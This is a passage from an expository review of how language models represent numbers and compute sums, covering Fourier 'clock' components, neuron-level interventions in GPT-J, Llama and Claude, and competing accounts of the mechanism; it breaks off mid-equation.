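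Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on text and arithmetic together, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The BitTokens encoding was close to perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and xVal did badly on everything. The FoNE paper reported a high multiplication score, but on much shorter numbers. BitTokens did worse than ordinary digit tokens at calculating averages, probably because a model that writes one digit at a time can spread the work over several steps. None of the encodings handled standard deviations or powers well.

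Accurate arithmetic does not require circles, since BitTokens achieve it without any smooth waves. In both BitTokens and FoNE, no single coordinate has to be very precise. A bit needs only two distinguishable values and a FoNE output digit only ten, while xVal's one coordinate would need up to 10¹⁵ to handle 15 digits.

Another encoding comes closest to the generalised helix. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, combine circles with power-of-ten periods, a feature for the number's logarithm and another for its sign:

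$$\mathrm{num}(x) = W\phi(x) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\log_{10}(|x|+1)\big) + e_{\mathrm{sign}}(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ holds the cosines and sines, $W$ is a learned matrix, the MLP is a small neural network, and $e_{\mathrm{sign}}$ is a learned vector for the number's sign. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on addition, with and without this encoder. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for numbers of the lengths used in training and for longer numbers.

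| Model and training length | Encoder | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, up to 6 digits | No | 30.18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small, up to 6 digits | Yes | 99.50 | 58.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, up to 15 digits | No | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, up to 15 digits | Yes | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, up to 20 digits | No | 76.12 | 0 | 0 |
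| Qwen3 0.6B, up to 20 digits | Yes | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |

We can't attribute these gains to combining circles and size, because the models also differed in other ways. GPT-2 received a new output module with direct access to the aligned digits of both operands. Llama and Qwen kept their normal output but were trained with extra objectives to represent properties such as the answer's length and its carries. Barman and colleagues did not test the encoder without the logarithm, so we don't know how much the logarithm contributed.

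The encoder made information about the sum much easier to read in Llama. A linear probe at the answer position identified the sum's last digit 84.8% of the time with the encoder and 12.7% without it, which is barely above chance. The model still failed on longer numbers. In Qwen, marking which digits belong to the same column, without the new encoder, got 34.2% of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer. This suggests that lining up the digits was a bigger obstacle at those lengths than how the numbers were represented.

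### Whether accuracy explains what models learn

Accuracy is a strong argument for a mixed code, but it is much less certain that language models learn theirs for that reason.

Kantamneni and Tegmark offer that explanation as a conjecture. They compare the model's use of circles to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule, and describe the circles as built-in redundancy that protects against imperfect representations. They suggest that future work look for error-correcting codes like those proposed for grid cells.

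However, size plus a last digit is a weak error-correcting code. The last digit can correct an error in the size, but the size is too rough to reveal that the last digit is off by one. The overlap between periods 2, 5 and 10 could reveal such an error, for example if the period-10 component gives 8 but the period-2 component gives an odd number. Researchers could test whether a model uses this overlap by slightly disturbing one periodic component and checking whether later layers restore the correct digit. Removing whole components, as Zhou and colleagues did in their earlier study of GPT-2-XL, shows whether the model depends on them but not whether one corrects another.

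The periods may also have a simpler origin in the statistics of text. Word vectors built from co-occurrence counts have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 even though they were not trained to add, so the pattern can arise without any need for accurate arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition with single-token numbers, whether circles emerged depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Accurate addition therefore does not seem to require circles.

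The components can be useful whatever their origin. In an earlier study, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch added less accurately than pretrained ones until they were given pretrained number embeddings.

A more direct test would be to train the same network on tasks that need exact answers and on tasks where a close answer is enough, then compare the number vectors. Golkar and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with one of their token-based encodings and found that the number embeddings formed a sharper curve after training on arithmetic than on planetary orbits. They suggest that the orbit task may be less sensitive to small changes in the numbers.

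## What happens to addition when either component is removed

If a model needs both components to add, removing either one should cause errors of a particular kind. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their study is the源 of the claim that MLP layers handle the approximate size of an answer while attention layers handle its remainders. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) still repeats this claim as background. The experiment gives good evidence that GPT-2-XL uses both components, but weaker evidence that it divides the work between layer types this neatly.

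### Rough answers before exact ones

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, so that every answer was a single token. They phrased the sums in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and held back 3,420 problems for testing. The model got 99.74% of these right.

The logit lens had shown that the answers in the middle layers are often within 10 of the sum before they are exact. Zhou and colleagues then applied the output matrix to single updates instead of the running total, to measure how much each MLP or attention layer raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers gave more weight to numbers near 108 than to distant ones. The MLP in layer 33 also raised the scores of even numbers. The attention part of layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10.

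The Fourier transform of these scores, averaged over the test problems for the last 15 layers, had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for both attention and MLP layers. Only the MLP layers also had strong components with long periods. A version of the model fine-tuned on multiplication had the same short periods plus one of about 3.3.

### 108 as a sum of five waves

The final scores are also a sum of waves. For 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues kept only the five strongest waves, and the sum of those still peaked at 108.

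The wave with a period of 520 is almost flat near 108. It loses only 0.007% of its height one step from its peak, so it barely separates 108 from 109. In GPT-2-XL, its peak isn't exactly at 108. The period-2 wave is at its highest at 108 and its lowest at 107 and 109, but it is just as high at 110 or 400. The long waves only need to be high in the right region, because the short waves separate the numbers within it.

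Zhou and colleagues also removed every wave except one from all the updates. With only the period-2 wave left, the model's answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. With only the period-520 wave left, the model gave the right sum about 3.5% of the time, and its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets parity right half the time but a sum right only once in 521 attempts.

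### How the filter works

The main experiment removes a whole range of waves at once. For each update $x$ from an MLP or attention layer, the filter finds the closest vector $y$ that contributes none of the unwanted waves to the scores:

$$\min_y \lVert x - y\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad B\,F\,W^U y = 0$$

The output matrix $W^U$ turns $y$ into a score for each number, $F$ expresses those scores as a sum of waves, and $B$ selects the waves that must be zero. The solution $y$ is a linear projection of $x$. The model adds $y$ to the residual stream in place of $x$, and the rest of the computation runs unchanged.

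Zhou and colleagues put the boundary at the 50th wave, which has a period of 520/50 = 10.4, so waves with a period of 10 or less count as high-frequency. The low frequencies include the slow waves that track size, but also the wave of period 100 and most of the others that encode the tens digit. The filter can separate the last digit from coarser information about the number, but it can't show whether the model represents that coarser information as a line or as a set of slow circles.

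The table shows the percentage of correct answers after filtering. Without any filter it is 99.7%.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies (periods above 10.4) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High frequencies (periods up to 10.4) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The last column is the best evidence that the model needs both components, since the model gets most sums wrong when either one is removed. The filter result is stronger evidence than the spectra because it measures how removing a component changes the answers. Fu and colleagues, who include all four of the 2024 study's authors, later named that study among those that had inferred too much from Fourier spikes, but the filter result doesn't depend on that inference.

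### How far MLPs and attention divide the work

Low frequencies matter mainly in the MLPs. Removing them from attention barely changes the model's accuracy, but removing them from the MLPs cuts it by almost two thirds, to 35.9%. Attention still contributes something, because removing them from both lowers accuracy further, to 5.9%.

The high frequencies are much less clearly divided between attention and the MLPs. The model still gets 78.4% of sums right when the MLPs are their only source, and 98.1% when attention is, so attention is the better source of remainders in this model. With neither source, it gets 27.1%. Removing both lowers accuracy by nearly 73 percentage points, while the losses from removing each one separately add up to only about 23. Each kind of layer can evidently make up for much of what is lost when the other is removed as a source.

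Removing high frequencies from the MLPs raises the number of wrong answers from about 9 to 65, and raises the validation loss, which also reflects how confident the model is, from 0.007 to 0.121. Zhou and colleagues say the removal has no impact on performance, which is nearly true of accuracy but not of loss.

The attention results are harder to interpret because the filter removes more directions for the high frequencies (about 420 of GPT-2-XL's 1,600) than for the low ones (about 100). In the MLPs, removing the low frequencies does far more damage, so the number of directions can't be the reason. In attention, removing the high frequencies does more damage, and some of that might come from the larger number of directions removed. Removing 420 random directions would have been a useful control.

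It is also unclear what the filter removes from attention. Information about 15 and 93 can reach the last position only through attention, and the model needs their sizes to estimate the sum. Yet the model performs almost as well without attention's low frequencies, so attention must carry the operands' sizes in directions that the filter leaves unchanged. The experiment shows that attention adds little to the approximate *answer*, but not that attention doesn't handle size.

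The same problem affects the remainders. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output, so an operand that attention has only copied can look like a contribution to the answer. Part of the drop to 78.4% could come from losing the last digits of 15 and 93 before any layer has added them. In GPT-J and Llama 3.1, MLPs do most of the adding, including for remainders, so the split in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL does not hold for every model.

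### The errors that each removal causes

The model's wrong answers fit the two-part description better than the accuracy figures do. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, often by 10, 50 or 100. For 15 + 93, it would give answers like 98, 158 or 208, which have the right last digit but the wrong size. The remaining spikes, at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, give all of these numbers the same score as 108.

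Without high frequencies in attention, the model's answers were still roughly the right size, and every error was smaller than 6, but the last digit was often wrong. If all 49 waves with periods above 10.4 were equally strong and peaked exactly at 108, their sum would be highest at 108, reach 94% of that height at 107 and 109, and drop below zero six steps away, which is similar to the observed limit on errors. Slow waves can therefore pick out the exact answer in principle, which may be why the model still got 27.1% of the sums right, but a small disturbance is enough to make a neighbouring number score higher. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch, which had no spikes at short periods, also made only small errors.

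Feucht and colleagues removed much less from Llama 3.1 8B, which they had not fine-tuned. They found two neurons in layer 18 that track whether a sum is odd or even, and set both to zero. Probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The model thus relies on this redundant period-2 signal to distinguish neighbouring answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark removed both components together in GPT-J. Deleting the helix directions from the first operand's vector damaged addition about as much as deleting the entire vector at that layer. The helix takes up at most nine of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, so very little else in the vector seems to matter for addition.

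### Errors in models without a filter

Unmodified models also make mistakes. Most errors in GPT-J, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are misses by multiples of 10, which resemble the errors GPT-2-XL makes without low frequencies. The share was smaller in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, but at 73% it was still far above the roughly 10% expected if errors were evenly spread. The inner layers of GPT-J and Phi-2 have the same Fourier spikes as the fine-tuned model, but Zhou and colleagues ran the filter only on GPT-2-XL. For the closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they had only the answers, and they present the link to periodic components as a hypothesis.

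Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the cause in GPT-J, which got 19.5% of its two-digit sums wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers, and these were usually off by exactly 10 and more often too low than too high.

Forgetting to carry, which would turn 17 + 25 into 32, was rejected as an explanation for the answers that were 10 too low because sums that need a carry were not overrepresented among them. It also would not produce answers that are 10 too high.

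They instead studied the last step, in which the model converts its representation of the sum into scores for the possible answers. They selected the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the scores and applied the logit lens to each. Most of these neurons raise and lower the scores of possible answers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the neuron's own response. In the model's final scores, the strongest period is most often 10, so the size component has to rule out the numbers 10 above and below the right answer.

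When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line through the scores for each problem, it almost always sloped downwards, which favours answers that are too low. They think this also explains why GPT-J makes most of its mistakes when the operands are large. On this account, the last digit is usually correct, and the model errs because the size signal is too weak to separate candidates that are 10 apart.

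*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports a compatible result for Llama 3 8B. It describes neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand, and together raise the score of the answer. Problems the model got wrong involved more of these neurons on average than problems it got right, but the neurons together raised the correct answer's score by less.

### Newer models and longer numbers

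GPT-J dates from 2021, and the other models in these error counts date from 2023 or earlier. Levy and Geva found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on sums of many short numbers. When they gave GPT-4o longer numbers rather than more numbers, its answers were also off by multiples of 100 and 1,000.

Feucht and colleagues saw errors of exactly 100 in Llama 3.1. They took the part of the vector that holds the sum from prompts such as "six months after August" (6 + 8 = 14) and inserted it into ordinary addition prompts. The model often answered 14, as expected, but the probability of 114 also rose and occasionally exceeded that of 14. They suggest that the copied part doesn't specify a hundreds digit because month calculations never require one.

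Carrying matters in models that write a sum one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model writes from left to right, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it has not yet written. For example, if the columns to the right add up to 1.51 units of the current column, the carry is 1. Most wrong digits were off by one, and they clustered where this total was close to a whole number and a small error in the estimate would change the carry.

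The carry thus depends on an approximate size, while the column's own sum modulo 10 is an exact remainder. Wen and colleagues trained a probe for each and used the two readings to correct the model's digits, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, but doing the same for the column reading raised it only to 90.5%, so the approximate part is again the main source of error.

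Larger models have similar trouble with long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when a column added up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the digits, an error that can't occur when each number is a single token.

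In multiplication, some small models keep part of a remainder even when they get a digit wrong. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. They take this as a sign that the model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits. But the parity of the whole number depends only on its last digit, so the tens digit's parity is a separate property. A model could get the tens digit's parity right by combining the last digit with the number's remainder modulo 4. For example, 26 and 36 end in the same digit but have remainders of 2 and 0. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and a small Gemma 4. Bolton and colleagues did not examine the internal computations of any of these models.

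## How the middle layers compute a sum

In "15 + 93 =", the operands are at two positions and the answer has to appear at a third. GPT-J has 28 layers to bring the numbers together, add them and score the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out roughly which layers do which job. They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier research on one-layer transformers trained on modular addition.

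### Copying the operands to one position

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last position to measure its effect. Seventeen heads together had 80% of the effect of all 448, and the researchers studied the top 20 more closely. They sorted these heads by separating each one's direct effect on the answer's score from its indirect effect through later layers.

Eleven of the 20 heads copy the helices of 15 and 93 to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14, and MLPs then use the copies. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, read the finished sum and pass it to the output scores. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, carry both the operands and the sum, so they may help with the addition.

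Llama 3 8B needs even fewer heads. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that six are enough to preserve 97% of its performance on addition, as long as all the MLPs stay in place. The model also uses three of the six for subtraction, multiplication and division. One copies the first operand, one the operator and one the second operand. The adding must happen at the last position, because performance didn't change when the researchers cut the positions these heads copy from off from everything before them. That cut kept the model from using 15 to start adding at 93.

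Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the layer where the copying ends. He took three-digit sums and replaced the vector at the last position with the one from another problem. This never produced the other problem's answer up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17 on. He also switched off attention from a chosen layer through the end of the network. Almost no correct answers remained when he started at layer 17, but at least 99.9% of them remained when he started at layer 18. This matches *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* exactly, since the last of the six heads in that study is in layer 16 counting from zero, which is layer 17 in Yan's numbering.

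### Adding the angles

Once both operands are at the last position, computing the size component of the sum takes little more computation. The residual stream adds up the attention heads' outputs, so if the heads write both sizes along the same direction, the value along that direction already represents the size of 15 + 93.

Clock hands don't add up this way. On the period-10 circle, 15 points to 180 degrees and 93 to 108 degrees. Adding the two hands as vectors gives one that points halfway between them, to 144 degrees, while the hand for 108 should point to 288 degrees. To add the angles $A$ and $B$ themselves, a network can use the identities

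$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

The cosine of 180 + 108 degrees is (−1)(−0.309) − (0)(0.951) = 0.309, and the sine is (0)(−0.309) + (−1)(0.951) = −0.951. These values place the hand at 288 degrees, which represents a last digit of 8. The same calculation works for every period without carrying.

At period 100 the result is 28.8 degrees, which is the position of both 8 and 108. Distinguishing them requires a linear component or a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark were surprised to find that many of the neurons that write the output scores use a period of 200, which their helix did not include. They suggest that this period may separate answers below 100 from answers above it.

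The best evidence for the Clock account comes from replacing the model's vectors. At some layers, inserting a helix for the sum at the last position, built from nine values, restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark then replaced the outputs of single MLPs with a fitted helix for the sum. From layer 14 to layer 18, the fit steadily improved, and most of these MLPs' effect went through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit worsened, and more of the effect went directly to the scores. They concluded that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$ and that MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Eleven MLPs, without those in layers 15, 24 and 25, had 95% of the effect of all 28, so not every layer in that range matters.

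They also looked at what single neurons read. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 of them, were enough to get 80% of the prompts right when the researchers held the others at their average values. For each of these neurons they fitted the total input, before the neuron's nonlinear function, with

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t}\Big[c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\Big)\Big]$$

where $t$ runs over $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and $T$ over 2, 5, 10 and 100. That is 27 adjustable constants for 10,000 pairs of operands, too few to fit an arbitrary pattern. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance that these neurons give with their real inputs. The fits for layers 14 to 18 depend mainly on $a$ and $b$ separately, and those for later layers mainly on $a+b$.

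### The multiplication step

The identities require the network to multiply a quantity computed from 15 by a quantity computed from 93. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does this multiplication, and they present its use of the identities as a hypothesis.

There is a good reason why it would be hard to find. A neuron in GPT-J computes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. The weighted sum can't multiply two entries, so any multiplication has to come out of the nonlinear function, for example through

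$$\cos A\cos B = \tfrac14\left[(\cos A+\cos B)^2-(\cos A-\cos B)^2\right]$$

Several neurons with roughly quadratic responses could together compute the product, without any single neuron containing it. Some one-layer transformers instead use the Pizza algorithm, which starts from half the summed angle, the direction given by adding the two clock hands as vectors. The experiments on GPT-J show the inputs and outputs of MLPs 14 to 18, but several methods would fit both.

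The account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where a helix for the sum restored less of the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect Llama's gated MLPs are the reason. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums of the vector, puts one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. Because these neurons can multiply directly, Llama may have learned methods that GPT-J could not.

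### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1

Feucht and colleagues studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B using questions about the calendar. They found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though its vectors at the months' names arrange the twelve months in a circle, which would make moving six steps around that circle a natural method.

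They used distributed alignment search to locate the step at the MLP of layer 18. Just before that MLP, swapping the part of the vector that holds the starting month changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate had dropped by about 80 points, and swapping the *resulting* month worked almost perfectly. The same pattern held for weekdays and 24-hour times. The circle of months was not readable at the last position until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the answer.

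To see what layer 18 had computed, the researchers patched its output into a different task. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made Llama answer 14, and such patches never made it answer with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. In reverse, patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February, and patches of this kind worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. When Llama got a months question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so in those cases the mistake came in converting the sum to a month.

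A few neurons compute most of the sum. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons in layer 18 by checking which ones write into the part of the vector that holds the sum. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The researchers think their selection missed some neurons with long periods. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the 28.

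Each neuron adds an arrow to the circle for its group's period, and the more active the neuron is, the longer the arrow. The group's arrows add up to one that points to the answer, so no single arrow has to. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each produce the correct angle for 22. Goodfire describes the layer as solving several small addition problems in parallel, one for each circle.

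Some of these neurons appear to perform the missing multiplication. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other weighted sum responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Multiplying them combines one fact about each operand, as the identities require. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the operands this way. In plain addition, none do, and both weighted sums respond to both operands instead. The product of two such sums still contains terms like $\cos A\cos B$, but it also contains unwanted terms that other neurons would have to cancel. A more decisive experiment would remove only the product terms and check whether the model still computes the sum of the operands.

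### Why 14 can come out as 114

The periods in layer 18 (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point in every cycle. This helps explain why 114 became more likely along with 14, and it fits Feucht and colleagues' suggestion that the patch doesn't specify a hundreds digit. Telling the two numbers apart requires something that changes more slowly. If the patch doesn't supply it, the model may use what remains of the original prompt, where the sum could be as high as 200. In that case 114 should be more likely when the original sum was above 100, which would be easy to check.

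Feucht and colleagues had to make the clock hands ten times their natural length to steer the answer, and Goodfire acknowledges in its post that this is not fully explained. The remaining size information might also explain it. To make Llama answer June instead of July for "four months after March", for example, they turned the hands from 7 to 6. This changed the angles but left any straight-line size component at the old sum, so the angles and the size component would have indicated different answers. Other copies of the sum elsewhere in the vector could have had the same effect.

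### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

GPT-J and Llama 3.1 are small models with public weights. Researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then mapped which features influence which others. Their main example is 36 + 59.

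The map has a rough path and an exact one. On the rough path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates one for sums ending in 5. The paths meet at the last position in features for sums ending in 95, which push the model towards its answer. The rough estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

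Suppressing features on one path left the other mostly intact. Without the feature for 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Without the feature for 9, it answered 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would give 92. Suppressing the feature for the pair spread the answers over about five neighbouring numbers. GPT-2-XL made similar errors after Zhou and colleagues removed the short-period components from its attention layers.

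The model needs features for *pairs* of digits because a feature can't pick out one sum from the separate operands. Before anything has combined the operands, a feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second. Suppose a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of those, and it can't respond only to sums of 5. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations of digits before it can recognise the sum. The argument also applies to GPT-J's ungated neurons, which would explain why they too need one set of layers to build the sum and another to read it.

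Claude also uses these features outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when Claude has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Like Llama with its months, Claude applies one adding mechanism to quite different texts. But it doesn't describe this mechanism correctly. When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

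Even the largest substitute built for this model reproduced the MLPs' output with an error of about 22%, and the map takes the model's attention patterns as given. The interventions on the real model are therefore better evidence than the map.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues instead that language models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. On this account, the models neither follow a general procedure for addition nor memorise the answers.

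The paper's main evidence is a classification of neurons in Llama 3 8B. For each arithmetic operation, the researchers took the 200 most influential neurons in each of the last 16 layers, 3,200 in total. They compared the prompts on which a neuron was most active with the prompts that fit a rule, and assigned the rule if at least 60% matched. This gave 91% of the neurons a label. The main types of rule are

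- ranges, such as a result between 150 and 180, which holds for 226 − 68
- remainders, such as an operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5
- digit patterns, such as a result whose tens digit is 6
- special cases, such as two equal operands.

The rules affect the answer. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. It didn't fall further partly because each prompt fits several rules.

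This account is compatible with the earlier work on Fourier features, although the paper calls that work only a partial view. The size component supplies the ranges, and the periodic components supply the remainders. In the first layer of Llama 3 8B, for example, the paper describes one neuron that responds to numbers above 100 and another that responds to numbers ending in 8.

The classification also can't distinguish a neuron that follows a discrete rule from one whose activity varies as a smooth wave. A neuron whose activity follows the cosine of $2\pi(a-2)/5$, as the Clock account would predict, is most active on exactly those prompts where $a$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. It gets a perfect score for that rule, even though its activity rises and falls smoothly, because the test considers only which prompts activate it most. Switching the neuron off would also do the most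 harm on those prompts.

The two accounts largely agree about single neurons but differ more on digit patterns. Describing a neuron for a tens digit of 6 takes several waves with periods of 100 or less, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits include only four periods. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for sums that *begin* with 9 or 95, which are awkward to describe with waves at all. Neurons like these may account for part of the performance lost with the fits for GPT-J.

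The accounts differ more seriously on what the neurons do together. If the neurons were an unordered collection of rules, we would have no reason to expect their combined output to have a simple form. In Llama 3.1 it does have one, because the arrows from 28 neurons add up to the correct angle on each circle, and later layers can use that result for a month as well as a number. One of those neurons on its own would still look like a rule about multiples of five. GPT-J builds the sum before reading it, which also fits a procedure better than an unordered collection of rules.

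The procedure isn't fully general. GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, but only 23% in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, where operands go up to 300. The prompts also differed, so the larger numbers may not explain the whole gap. Still, a general procedure for addition would not do so much worse on 226 + 68 than on 26 + 68. The Clock account describes well how GPT-J adds numbers below 100, the range on which its helix was fitted, but much less is known about how it adds larger ones.

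### The same sum in code and in words

The evidence for the Clock and the bag of heuristics comes mostly from bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as short stories. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by influence, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction.

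The model solved some problems in one format but got them wrong in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

The experiment shows that the later layers represent the answer in much the same way in all three formats. It does not establish the stronger conclusion Naganna and colleagues draw, that the formats share one arithmetic circuit which a difficult wording fails to activate properly. The successful run has already computed the answer, and the neurons they copied include those in the last layers, which write it to the output. The patch may therefore transfer a finished answer without repairing the calculation.

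Their classification of the shared neurons also supports this. The table shows how many neurons received each type of label for addition in the 8-billion-parameter model. A neuron can have several labels.

| Rule applies to | Symbols | Code | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern of the result | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Range of the result | 387 | 389 | 411 |
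| Digit pattern of an operand | 222 | 226 | 292 |
| Range of an operand | 167 | 96 | 175 |
| Remainder of an operand | 17 | 11 | 19 |

Most labels concern the result, as expected in layers that read a sum more than they compute it. The label counts hardly change between formats, but the labels of individual neurons are less stable. For addition, only 53.9% of neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Some of this instability could be noise from the 60% threshold, since a small change can add or remove a label when a neuron is near the threshold.

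### Digits in the last layers

After layer 17, attention no longer matters for the sums that Yan studied, and the model only has to turn one vector into an answer. He tested whether single digits can be edited at this stage. To find a direction for a tens digit of 5, he averaged the vectors for sums with that digit and subtracted the average for sums with other tens digits. Removing the direction for 2 and adding the one for 5 should change an answer of 423 to 453. He counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the exact number expected.

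These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions learned from sums in the 400s mostly failed on sums in the 700s, and the directions for different hundreds digits became less similar in deeper layers. When Yan rotated the directions from one group to fit those of the other, most of the edits worked again. Random rotations and rotations meant for a different hundreds digit did not help.

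If the tens digit had its own separate component, the same direction would work for every hundreds digit. Circular components with long periods would behave more as Yan observed. On a circle of period 1,000, the steps from 420 to 450 and from 720 to 750 have the same length but point in directions 108 degrees apart, so the direction for a given change in the tens digit rotates as the hundreds digit changes.

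It isn't strong evidence for one, though. Any code that keeps the ten digits at the same distances from one another in each group would also allow a good rotation, even if the ten directions within each group were unrelated. Yan also fitted each rotation to directions from both groups, so we would expect some success. Measuring the angle of the rotation would be more informative, because a circle of period 1,000 has to turn by 36 degrees for each step in the hundreds digit, while unrelated directions need not.

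## Comparing and estimating with the size component

A model can decide whether 15 or 93 is larger from a rough size for each number. It could in principle leave unused the periodic components, which carry details such as 15 being odd or 93 ending in 3. The helix experiments on GPT-J are tentative evidence that size can be enough, since a smooth polynomial did as well as the full helix on integer division. Comparison is a better test, because researchers have traced it through a model step by step.

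### One direction for each number

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", after one solved example. The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. To find out how, they patched parts of the vectors between pairs with the larger number in different positions. A successful patch from (99, 61) into (12, 61) makes the model pick the first number and answer 12 instead of 61.

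Using distributed alignment search, they found one direction, $u$, that controls this outcome. It is in the residual stream after layer 13, at the last digit of the first number. Swapping only the position along $u$ gave the predicted answer in 94% of 400 test cases. The swap does not use the curve that the numbers form in a PCA plot.

Attention head 14 in layer 14 then copies the first number to the position of the second. The vector there now contains

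$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

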